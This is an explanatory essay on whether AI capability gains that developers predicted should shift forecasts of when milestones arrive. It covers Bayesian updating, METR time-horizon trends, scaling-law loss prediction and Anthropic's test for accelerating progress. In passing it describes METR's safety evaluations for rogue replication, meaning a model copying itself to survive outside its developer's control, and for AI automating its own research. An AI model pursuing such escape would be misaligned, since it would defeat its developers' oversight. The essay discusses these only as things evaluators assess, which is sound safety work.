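# Whether expected capability gains should change forecasts of AI progress

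## What a timeline forecast is, and whose expectations count

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a stated level of ability, called a milestone. Milestones range from taking over a programmer's job to doing nearly all office work. Research groups, AI companies and bloggers publish these forecasts, and many revise their dates when a new model comes out. A model that does far better or far worse than anyone predicted is plainly a reason to reconsider a forecast. It is harder to decide whether a forecast should change after an expected gain, which is an advance close to what a named party, usually the model's developer, predicted beforehand.

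Suppose a company predicts internally that its next model will complete software tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, and the model does. Before its release, two careful forecasters both had 2032 as their best guess for the full automation of AI research. One stays at 2032 because she had assumed all along that the company would succeed. The other moves to 2030 because he hadn't been sure that it could.

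The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 produced something close to this. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* began a couple of weeks earlier as a list of ideas about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to the newsletter, the launch changed none of these ideas but prompted one addition, about how often GPT-5 misjudged which questions needed careful thought. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, moved his dates later after seeing GPT-5 and that year's other results. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, even though he judged that progress in 2025 had been on or somewhat above trend. The comparison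 is loose, since the newsletter's list was not a dated forecast and Greenblatt does not discuss what OpenAI itself had predicted for GPT-5.

A year later, when many forecasts were moving the other way, 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) asked what people could have learned about AI so quickly that they did not already know on some level.

### Reading a forecast

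Suppose a forecaster gives the following probabilities for the arrival of a milestone. The numbers are invented.

| Milestone arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| In 2028 | 15% | 25% |
| In 2029 | 15% | 40% |
| In 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| 2031 to 2035 | 20% | 70% |
| 2036 to 2045 | 15% | 85% |
| After 2045, or never | 15% | 100% |

The running total reaches 50% at the end of 2030, which is the forecast's median, so she thinks the milestone is as likely as not to arrive by then. She gives a 25% chance that it arrives by the end of 2028. People would probably report this forecast as "her timeline is 2030", which is reasonable shorthand, but she also gives a 30% chance that the milestone arrives after 2035 or never.

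A forecast can change substantially while its median stays the same. If news leads her to move five points from the first row to 2029, the running total still reaches 50% at the end of 2030, but her probability of arrival by the end of 2027 has halved, which matters a lot to anyone planning for 2027. Greenblatt's revision was somewhat similar. His probability for the start of 2029 fell by ten points, while his probability for the start of 2033 fell by only five, from 50% to 45%. He also saw a case for raising the later figure, since steady progress made him more confident in extrapolating the trend, but he thought the absence of a faster-than-usual year outweighed it.

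Published forecasts tend to have a long tail of late dates. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The first two dates are seven years apart, and the last two are eleven. One reason for the long tail, according to a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that computing power and the human research workforce will grow more slowly later on, so if the milestone is delayed, the remaining probability spreads over more years.

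These dates are hard to interpret without knowing how each forecaster defines the milestone. Alexander defines AGI as an AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He forecasts separately when AI will actually do half of those jobs, and gives only an even chance that this will happen less than ten years after AGI. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028. His date and Alexander's are about six years apart, and some unknown part of that gap comes from the definitions, since an AI could replace programmers well before it could do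 most other office work.

### How evidence moves a probability

The arithmetic of changing one's mind is the same for AI as for a kitchen. Say a household hires a builder who promises to finish a new kitchen in eight weeks. Having heard mixed reports, they give the promise a 50% chance. That figure is their prior, the probability they hold before the evidence comes in. After two weeks the old kitchen is gone and the new wiring is in, just as the builder's schedule had it. The household reckons that a builder who is going to finish on time would hit that early target 90% of the time, and that a builder who is going to overrun would hit it 60% of the time. (All these numbers are invented too.)

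Dividing 90% by 60% gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which means the evidence is 1.5 times as probable if the builder will be on time as it is if the builder will be late. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. This is the posterior, the household's probability after seeing the evidence.

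If the household had thought a late builder would also hit the early target 90% of the time, the ratio would have been 1 and the posterior would have stayed at 50%. They would have learned nothing from the wiring about the eighth week. So even when good early progress is very likely, the household also has to ask how likely it would be from a builder who will finish late.

### What forecasters measure

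Most of the evidence about AI progress comes as scores, and three measures recur.

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The evaluator METR estimates it by timing human programmers on a range of tasks and then giving AI models the same tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Those figures use a 50% success rate, and the horizon can be much shorter at a higher rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

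The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), made by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with an uncertainty range from about 152 to 158. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which it also applies to unreleased models.

Developers first train a base model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. *Log-perplexity*, or pretraining loss, measures how badly the base model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports scores on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a much more recent model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects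 that this leaves out at least half the picture, because developers also add a great deal of ability after pretraining.

### Expected by whom?

Someone who calls a score "expected" may mean that they predicted it themselves, that it lies on the trend, or that the developer predicted it. Often only some of these are true.

The arithmetic above requires the forecaster's own prediction, which can be higher or lower than the trend. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that progress in 2025 would be very fast, with perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by the time he wrote. GPT-5's three-hour horizon was well in line with the trend but shorter than he had thought possible. A group's average prediction can also differ from those of its members. After forecasters overshot on one benchmark, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advised that forecasters as a whole should not revise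 their views much, but that individuals still might, because they had started from different beliefs. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 had tended to predict higher scores than people who expected it later.

"On trend" means close to the line through earlier models' results on the same measure. METR described OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, as on trend. Whether a model is on trend depends on which line is used. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, whereas *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 revision, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months. Starting from GPT-5's 3 hours, the slower line gives about 5.4 hours six months later and the faster one about 9.8. Claude Opus 4.6 arrived six months after GPT-5 with an estimated 12 hours, more than double the first figure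 and only modestly above the second. METR's uncertainty range for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the measurement is compatible with both lines.

Even with more data, forecasters still have to choose which trend to use. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted later results that were not used to fit it. On three of the measures, including the ECI and time horizon, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, with the steeper one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering). Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and the paper concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. Reporting that a model was on trend therefore tells readers little unless the forecaster also says which trend.

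The developer's expectation is the hardest of the three for outsiders to see, since companies make most of their predictions about unreleased models in private. Anthropic has, however, said publicly that it expects powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%, using its own more precise definition. If such a system did arrive on schedule, it would surprise the outside forecaster much more than the company. Forecasters split in a similar way in November 2026, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought this was consistent with what the companies had been saying and made only minor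 changes to his forecasts. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, brought one of his medians forward by about three years.

This resolves much of the disagreement over expected gains. If the first forecaster in the opening example had privately predicted ten hours and the second had predicted six, the model surprised only the second, whatever the company expected. The puzzle remains only if both had predicted ten.

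Even then they may have held that prediction with very different confidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he gave a 40% chance to a horizon between 9 and 12 hours, 35% to something shorter and 25% to something longer, while she gave 95% to the same 9-to-12-hour range. Either could truthfully say "I expected about ten hours", but a result in that range rules out outcomes to which he had given 60% and she had given only 5%. Whether this should change his dates depends on what he thought those other outcomes would imply for them. If he had thought that a shorter horizon would mean a slowdown lasting years, he now has less reason to expect one.

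"Expected" also has a technical sense in statistics, the average over all outcomes, which can mislead. Someone who thinks horizons of 4 hours and 16 hours are equally likely has an expected value of 10 hours, even though they have not predicted a 10-hour horizon.

Forecasters take four positions on whether an expected capability gain should change a forecast when it arrives. Some say it should not, because of conservation of expected evidence, the rule that today's probability must already equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later. Others reply that a prediction can fail until it comes true, so a confirmed one should still change a forecast. A third group distinguishes insiders, who have access to a developer's unreleased models and internal data, from outsiders, who do not. They argue that an outsider who finds out what insiders expected has learned something, provided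 the insiders have a trustworthy record. A fourth group doubts that a score, predicted or not, helps much in forecasting when a milestone will arrive.

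## How developers form expectations and how these are used as benchmarks

In the example of the two forecasters, the company had not yet finished its model when it predicted ten hours. Developers can make such predictions because a very large training run behaves, in some respects, like a much smaller and cheaper one.

### Predicting a large model from small ones

Engineers first train a series of small models with the method they plan to use for a large model, giving each one more computing power (compute) than the last. They fit a curve to the small models' losses and extend it to the large model's compute budget to predict its loss. They record this prediction before starting the expensive training run and compare it with the actual loss when the run ends.

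The curve often has the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nothing can predict every next word of a text. The term aC^b is the rest of the model's loss, which shrinks as compute grows because b is negative.

| Run | Compute (arbitrary units) | Loss | Gap above the floor |
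|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1.40 | 0.80 |
| Small | 100 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Small | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Large (predicted) | 100,000,000 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

A developer might train a series of small models and find that loss falls by 0.40 over the first hundredfold increase in compute and by 0.20 over the next, to 0.80. If the fall keeps halving with each hundredfold increase, loss will approach a floor of 0.60. A large model with 10,000 times the compute of the biggest small one gets two more of these increases, so its predicted loss is 0.65. If the finished model's loss is 0.65, the developer got the gain it expected. If it is 0.75, the engineers will probably look for a fault in the code or the data before they reject the curve.

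OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. Trying many settings on a model of GPT-4's size was impractical, so OpenAI needed training methods that behaved predictably at every scale. Shortly after the run started, and without using any partial results, its researchers predicted the model's final loss on internal code that they had kept out of the training data. They extrapolated from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was very accurate.

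Loss is hard to interpret, so OpenAI also predicted something closer to a skill, GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. This time it extrapolated from smaller models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The average of −log(pass rate) across problems fell roughly as a power of compute. With natural logarithms, an average of 2.3 corresponds to a typical pass rate of 10%, and halving it to 1.15 raises the typical pass rate to about 32%. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems, since very low pass rates are hard to estimate, and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. Their predictions, registered before training finished, were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the rest, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

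Other abilities were harder to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the pattern. GPT-4 also scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the 10th, but OpenAI reported no advance prediction of that result. A year later, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) still treated the problem as open.

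Part of the difficulty is that a test score can hide gradual improvement. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 20% and one wrong answer 25%. A larger model gives them 30% and 35%. It has become better at predicting the right answer, but it still picks the wrong one and scores zero. (These numbers are invented.)

Extrapolating from a curve fitted to small runs also assumes that the training method stays the same. A developer can use the curve to predict the gains from more compute with the current method, but not those from ideas nobody has had yet. To predict how capable a model will be two years ahead, a company has to guess how much its own researchers will discover, and it usually bases that guess on the trend across its earlier models.

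### What outsiders can see

Outsiders could check very little of the GPT-4 prediction. OpenAI published the shape of the curve but withheld the model's size, training compute and training data, and it charted compute relative to GPT-4's, which it set to 1. The company said it planned to register predictions across various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped others would do the same.

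Developers have since disclosed more results, though mostly after the fact. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November 2026, and Anthropic has begun to report scores on its AECI. METR's assessment of Anthropic, from the same month, drew on the company's internal data. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models and estimates of model progress, and had interviewed researchers. Anthropic then redacted much of what METR wrote. McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others speed up.

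Outsiders usually judge a new model against a public trend line. That trend line can differ greatly from the developer's own prediction, especially if the developer already knows it has found a better training method.

### Expected gains as reassurance

METR evaluated GPT-5 for OpenAI in August 2025. Two of the dangers it considered were that AI might automate AI research, and that a model might copy itself and survive outside its developer's control, which METR calls rogue replication. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for OpenAI's earlier model o3. (The figure of 3 hours given earlier comes from a list published after METR had revised its tasks.)

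The result was near the upper edge of METR's forecast, but METR still counted it as on trend. This mattered because METR's safety argument assumed on-trend improvement. If models are far from being dangerous and each new one improves by roughly the usual amount, the next few should also be safe. METR concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to pose either risk.

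Three months later METR reused that conclusion for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It checked whether the new model fitted the trend, projected the trend forward, and compared the projection with the abilities the dangerous scenarios would require. METR also looked for changes that could make the trend unreliable, such as a new architecture, new training incentives or new ways for the model to act in the world. It found none that mattered for these risks, and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

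As with Claude Opus 4.6, whether GPT-5 beat expectations depended on which trend line it was compared with. METR's original time-horizon paper, by Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) among others, gave a horizon of around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out about five and a half months before GPT-5. The horizon was doubling every seven months, according to the paper, though that time might already have shortened in 2024. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would have reached roughly 1 hour 25 minutes by GPT-5's release. METR (2026) later gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024 on the same set of tasks, and at that rate the horizon would have reached about 2 hours 20 minutes. GPT-5's horizon was well above the first projection and almost exactly matched the second. METR (2025) wrote that autumn that recent progress might have outpaced the long-term trend.

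This kind of reassurance is weak because even very large gains are unsurprising if the trend is steep enough. Suppose, as an invented threshold, that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Starting from 2 hours 17 minutes, that is just over six doublings away, which would take about three and a half years at a doubling time of seven months, or about 22 months at a doubling time of 109 days. Every model up to and including the one that crosses the threshold could be on trend.

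Evaluators also revise their trend estimates as new results come in. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for models' time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the time horizon by about 10 and the second by about 17. Someone using the second estimate as a benchmark would therefore expect a year's progress that would have seemed alarming against the first.

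METR compares projected models with the abilities that would make them dangerous. Its argument depends mainly on this comparison, and it uses the trend only to estimate how long the conclusion will hold. A developer that reported "as expected" without making such a comparison would have given no reason to think its model was safe.

### Departures from the line as an alarm

One argument for using trend lines as benchmarks is that a departure from one may be the earliest sign that the pace of progress has changed. A model that is far from dangerous can still be evidence that dangerous models will arrive sooner than expected.

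Anthropic built a test on this idea for the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic was mainly concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold meant to catch such a loop early. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically accelerates progress, for instance by doubling its pace. Anthropic reasoned that AI could not be speeding up progress if overall progress had not sped up at all, and that if it had, someone would have to find the cause.

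To measure the pace, the company used its AECI. The index relies on item response theory, a method from exam scoring that estimates each test's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the same results. Anthropic combined scores from about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models were in Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks were internal. It then kept only the Anthropic models that had set a new high when they appeared, and fitted two straight lines to their scores over time, one for the earlier period and one for the later. The slope ratio is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 would mean that scores were rising twice as fast in the later period.

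The ratio of the later line's slope to the earlier line's was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break between the lines. A hypothetical example shows why this choice can matter so much. Suppose a company's best score rises by one point a month, reaching 12, 16 and 20 in months 12, 16 and 20. In month 24 a new model scores 30, when the earlier trend predicted 24. If the later line starts at month 20, it rises ten points in four months, so the ratio is 2.5. If it starts at month 12, it must also fit the models from months 16 and 20, and the ratio is only about 1.3.

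With so few models, one unusual result can change the ratio substantially. Anthropic also warned that few existing benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the model's score, and that the faster pace might not continue. The company still concluded that its progress had sped up.

Other measurements suggest that the jump was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend, though that covers only one kind of skill. By Anthropic's later figures, Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above a trend line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, a lead of roughly five months. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was only about one point above the same line, but it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its result could not show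 whether the most capable models were still improving at the faster pace.

The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered what would follow if time horizons now doubled every month, though it noted that Mythos Preview might be an outlier. Monthly doubling would multiply the time horizon by about 4,000 in a year, and one model is weak evidence for such a large increase. But anyone who waits for several more models before accepting that the pace has changed loses much of the early warning.

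### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic attributed the bend to human research. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and reported that they had made those gains without significant help from the AI models of the time. These interviews are the most direct evidence in the company's case and the hardest to check, because the details are commercially and scientifically sensitive. Anthropic acknowledged this and gave external reviewers more information.

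Its next argument was that scores up to Mythos Preview reflect the research that produced that model, so any AI help must have come from earlier models. That is correct, but it also means the test cannot measure how much a new model will speed up the development of its successors, which is what Anthropic most needs to know.

The company also surveyed its technical staff, who reported on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Progress speeds up by less than productivity does because research also needs compute for large experiments. Anthropic estimated that the overall speedup in progress was less than twofold, and that a twofold speedup would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply that a fourfold productivity gain makes progress only about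 1.3 times as fast. The estimate depends heavily on that power, which is hard to measure.

Anthropic employees made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced major research contributions on its own, but the company found these claims overstated when it followed up. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach specified by a person. Anthropic followed up only on positive claims, which it acknowledged could bias its assessment.

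These arguments make it plausible that AI had not yet doubled the pace, but they do not rule out a smaller effect. Anthropic said it was moderately less confident than before that the risk was still absent. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly because its staff used the model daily and judged that it was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

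METR had serious doubts about this sort of evidence. In May 2026, it published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, where Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models automating research was very low. METR found that the staff survey behind this argument provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, their framing could have skewed the answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier METR research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

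The reviewers' more basic objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before fully automating it. The Mythos Preview system card does consider this possibility and treats it as unlikely by default, but still relies partly on a small staff survey.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had its own evaluations, and the model had by then been public for some time without any reports of it automating a key field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the February report. An "as expected" verdict can therefore be right even when the developer's published reasons for it are poor, but outsiders who have only those reasons should give the verdict less weight.

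### Expectations as a trigger

By August 2026 Anthropic was more cautious. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its new risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. On 2 November, Anthropic amended the securities filing for its planned stock market listing. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes the amendment's warning that the company could imminently meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic based the warning on its internal estimates and its expectations of future models.

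Eight days later, Anthropic announced in a further amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies whether a company-wide speed-up has already happened or Anthropic only expects one.

Developers have good reason to act on an expected acceleration before they can measure it. Infobae reports that Anthropic is concerned that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. The slope test has the same limitation because it needs finished models. If safety measures take months to put in place, a company that waits for the measured slope to double will have them ready too late.

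However, nobody outside the company can check the forecast when the company acts on it. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, and that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures describe the present, and neither measures research progress. The Mythos Preview system card had already warned that doubling output per person would not double the pace of research.

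The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also asks for forecasts. Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and others drew up the chapter, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories divide each serious risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. For each risk, they must then provide "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest tier any of their existing models has reached.

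The estimates can be ranges of dates or probability distributions, and companies can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other developers. Companies must justify the estimates and state their assumptions and uncertainties. They also send the unredacted framework containing the estimates to the European AI Office, and reassess it at least once a year after they put a model on the market. Before releasing a model, a company must also describe in general terms how the capabilities of future versions of the model may differ.

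Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a forecast can require a company to act before the predicted model exists. If the company can reasonably foresee that its model's risks will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures before going ahead, such as adding safeguards or restricting the release. The Code's timeline requirement concerns when models will reach the next risk tier. OpenAI registered a predicted score for GPT-4 before training it, but the Code does not require companies to do this, so even the AI Office may be unable to tell whether a new model was as capable as its developer expected.

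## The view that an expected gain is no news

In the opening example, the forecaster who stayed at 2032 had assumed all along that the company's model would succeed. People who hold that an expected gain is no news think she was right to stay. She accounted for the score when she became confident it was coming, so moving her dates now would count it twice.

Proponents of this view also argue that if a forecaster brings her dates forward every time a model does as well as predicted, and she thinks the next three models probably will, she can already expect her dates to be earlier next year than they are today. If she trusts the judgement she will have then, she has no reason to wait to move them.

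Philosophers call a version of this idea the Reflection Principle. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) treats a person's future self as an adviser she defers to completely. Roughly, she should believe today what she expects her future self to believe, provided she won't have forgotten anything she knows now.

### Why the expected changes cancel out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named the rule behind this argument in his 2007 essay "Conservation of Expected Evidence". The rule follows from elementary probability theory. The reference page *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives its more formal names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

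Let H be the claim that the milestone arrives by the end of 2030, and let E be the event that the new model gets the score its developer predicted. E either happens or it doesn't, so the law of total probability splits H into two parts:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one of them multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore:

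P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the forecaster's probability today. The right side is the average of the two probabilities she might hold after seeing the result, each weighted by its chance of being the one she ends up with. Rearranging gives:

[P(H|E) − P(H)] × P(E) = [P(H) − P(H|not E)] × P(not E)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives the milestone a 34% chance and the predicted score a 90% chance. If missing the score would lower her forecast for the milestone to 16%, achieving it can raise her forecast only to 36%. The 18-point fall is nine times as large as the 2-point rise because a miss is one-ninth as likely as a success.

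Under the rule, a forecaster can predict which way her probability will move, though people sometimes think she can't. In this example she is 90% sure that it will go up, but she can't expect it to go up on average.

### How far an expected result can move a forecast

The same algebra gives an exact limit. By definition, P(H|E) is P(H and E) divided by P(E). H and E together can't be more probable than H alone, so:

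P(H|E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

A result she gave probability p can therefore raise any other probability by a factor of at most 1/p. If p is 0.9, her 34% can rise to at most about 38%, and only if she had been certain that a miss would rule out reaching the milestone by the end of 2030.

The limit also applies to the 66% chance that the milestone does not arrive by then. That chance can rise to at most about 73%, so her forecast can't fall below about 27%. The table gives the range for other values of p, again starting from an invented forecast of 34%.

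| Probability she gave the result | Lowest possible forecast afterwards | Highest possible forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 33.3% | 34.3% |
| 95% | 30.5% | 35.8% |
| 90% | 26.7% | 37.8% |
| 75% | 12.0% | 45.3% |
| 40% | 0% | 85.0% |

The two forecasters both expected a time horizon of about ten hours, but she gave a 95% chance to the range from 9 to 12 hours and he gave it 40%. If both had started with a forecast of 34%, a result in that range could not have raised hers by as much as two points, but it could have more than doubled his.

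To use the limit properly, she has to set p for everything she learns, taken together. A release might give her the score she expected but also reveal that the model cost a tenth of what she had assumed. If she had thought such a low cost unlikely, she may change her forecast a lot because of the cost rather than the score.

The limits on how much each result can raise a forecast also multiply. Five results in a row, each with a 90% chance given the ones before, have a joint probability of about 59%. Together they could raise a 34% forecast to almost 58%, although none was a surprise.

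### Being surprised by what one predicted

Joe Carlsmith's 2023 essay "Predictable updating about AI risk" applies the rule to how people react to new models. The essay is about the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe rather than arrival dates, but the arithmetic is the same. Many people became much more worried after using GPT-4, which was reasonable for anyone who hadn't expected AI to improve so fast. Carlsmith criticizes people, himself included, who had expected it and became more worried anyway. If they could foresee that the next model would make them more worried, they should have been more worried already.

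In his main example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, which was then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But because GPT-6 is a long way off and hard to picture, they guess that they would put the chance at only 20% if it were scary smart, which gives 18% today. When GPT-6 arrives and is scary smart, they jump to 50%.

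Carlsmith points out that such a person could lose money. While they think they would be at 20%, they will agree to sell a ticket for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary, where the ticket pays $100 in the event of a catastrophe. When the time comes to hand the ticket over, they value it at $50. (The example ignores the difficulty of collecting.)

Carlsmith had followed the field for years and expected language models to improve quickly, but he still felt surprised when he tried the latest ones. He thinks this is because people picture distant events in the abstract, while gut feelings respond to concrete events. A recruit may say that the trenches will be horrible and that some of his friends will die, and still be unprepared when it happens. Similarly, most people know that they will die, but some take it in only when a doctor shows them their scans.

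He found that he had often pictured nothing at all when he thought about AI. He had used Siri, but it had not occurred to him that he might one day talk to something much smarter. In 2023 researchers put 25 AI characters in a simulated town, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. When he saw the paper, he felt more inclined to think he was living in a simulation himself, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he had agreed.

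On this account, someone's strong reaction to a new model is poor evidence that the model was news, because they may have had the information all along and failed to use it. Carlsmith suggests imagining the future model in detail and asking what one would believe on seeing it. He usually trusts his later self, who will know more, but he allows for exceptions. People with a fear of flying, for example, know they will overestimate the chance of a crash once on the plane, so they shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance.

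He applied the test to his own numbers. In 2021 he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. These implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI did exist. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that when faced with it, and soon more than doubled his estimate. He reasons that nobody should give more than a 1/x chance to their probability later growing x times, so in 2021 he should have seen at most a 50% chance of his estimate doubling. He concluded that the old number had probably just been wrong. In such cases, he advises correcting the mistake at once, even if that looks inconsistent.

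Some forecasters have behaved much as this view recommends. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's past medians for AGI. His median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, while OpenAI released GPT-4 and its first reasoning model. When he moved to 2028 in February 2025, he mainly credited an argument his colleagues had been developing. Lifland, by contrast, moved from 2060 to 2050 in July 2022, after badly underestimating AI progress on a mathematics benchmark and a general knowledge benchmark. Mowshowitz's minor changes in November 2026 also fit the view. However, a steady median is only weak evidence of how someone reasons, because several changes may have cancelled out.

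### Dramatic events

Scott Alexander's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024) gives similar advice about news in general. He thinks people should estimate beforehand how often shocking things happen, prepare accordingly, and change their minds only a little when one happens. He argues that anyone who had looked at the record of terrorism before the attacks of 11 September 2001 could have predicted an enormous attack every fifty years or so. The United States instead took the attacks as proof that the world had changed.

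Alexander's example is whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Someone is evenly split between two theories. Under one, the chance of a lab leak causing a pandemic is 33% per decade, and under the other it is 10%, so their overall estimate is about 21%. This rises to 27.5% if they learn that COVID-19 was a lab leak and falls to about 20% if they learn that it wasn't. Alexander thinks that anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at the higher figure should probably ban it at the lower one too.

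The estimate rose by only about six points because both theories allowed for leaks, which made a leak only 3.3 times as probable on one as on the other. The 1/p limit doesn't explain the small rise, since a leak had only about a one-in-five chance and the estimate could have more than quadrupled within that limit. Even a startling AI model might therefore justify only a small change in forecasts, if it was fairly likely under every serious view of how AI is progressing.

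Alexander makes exceptions for events that expose a flaw in someone's model of the world, and for events they had thought almost impossible. The first exception matters a great deal for AI, because his advice works best when events recur at a steady rate that people can estimate from a long record, and AI progress can speed up. Anthropic, for example, decided that its own progress had sped up by the time of Mythos Preview.

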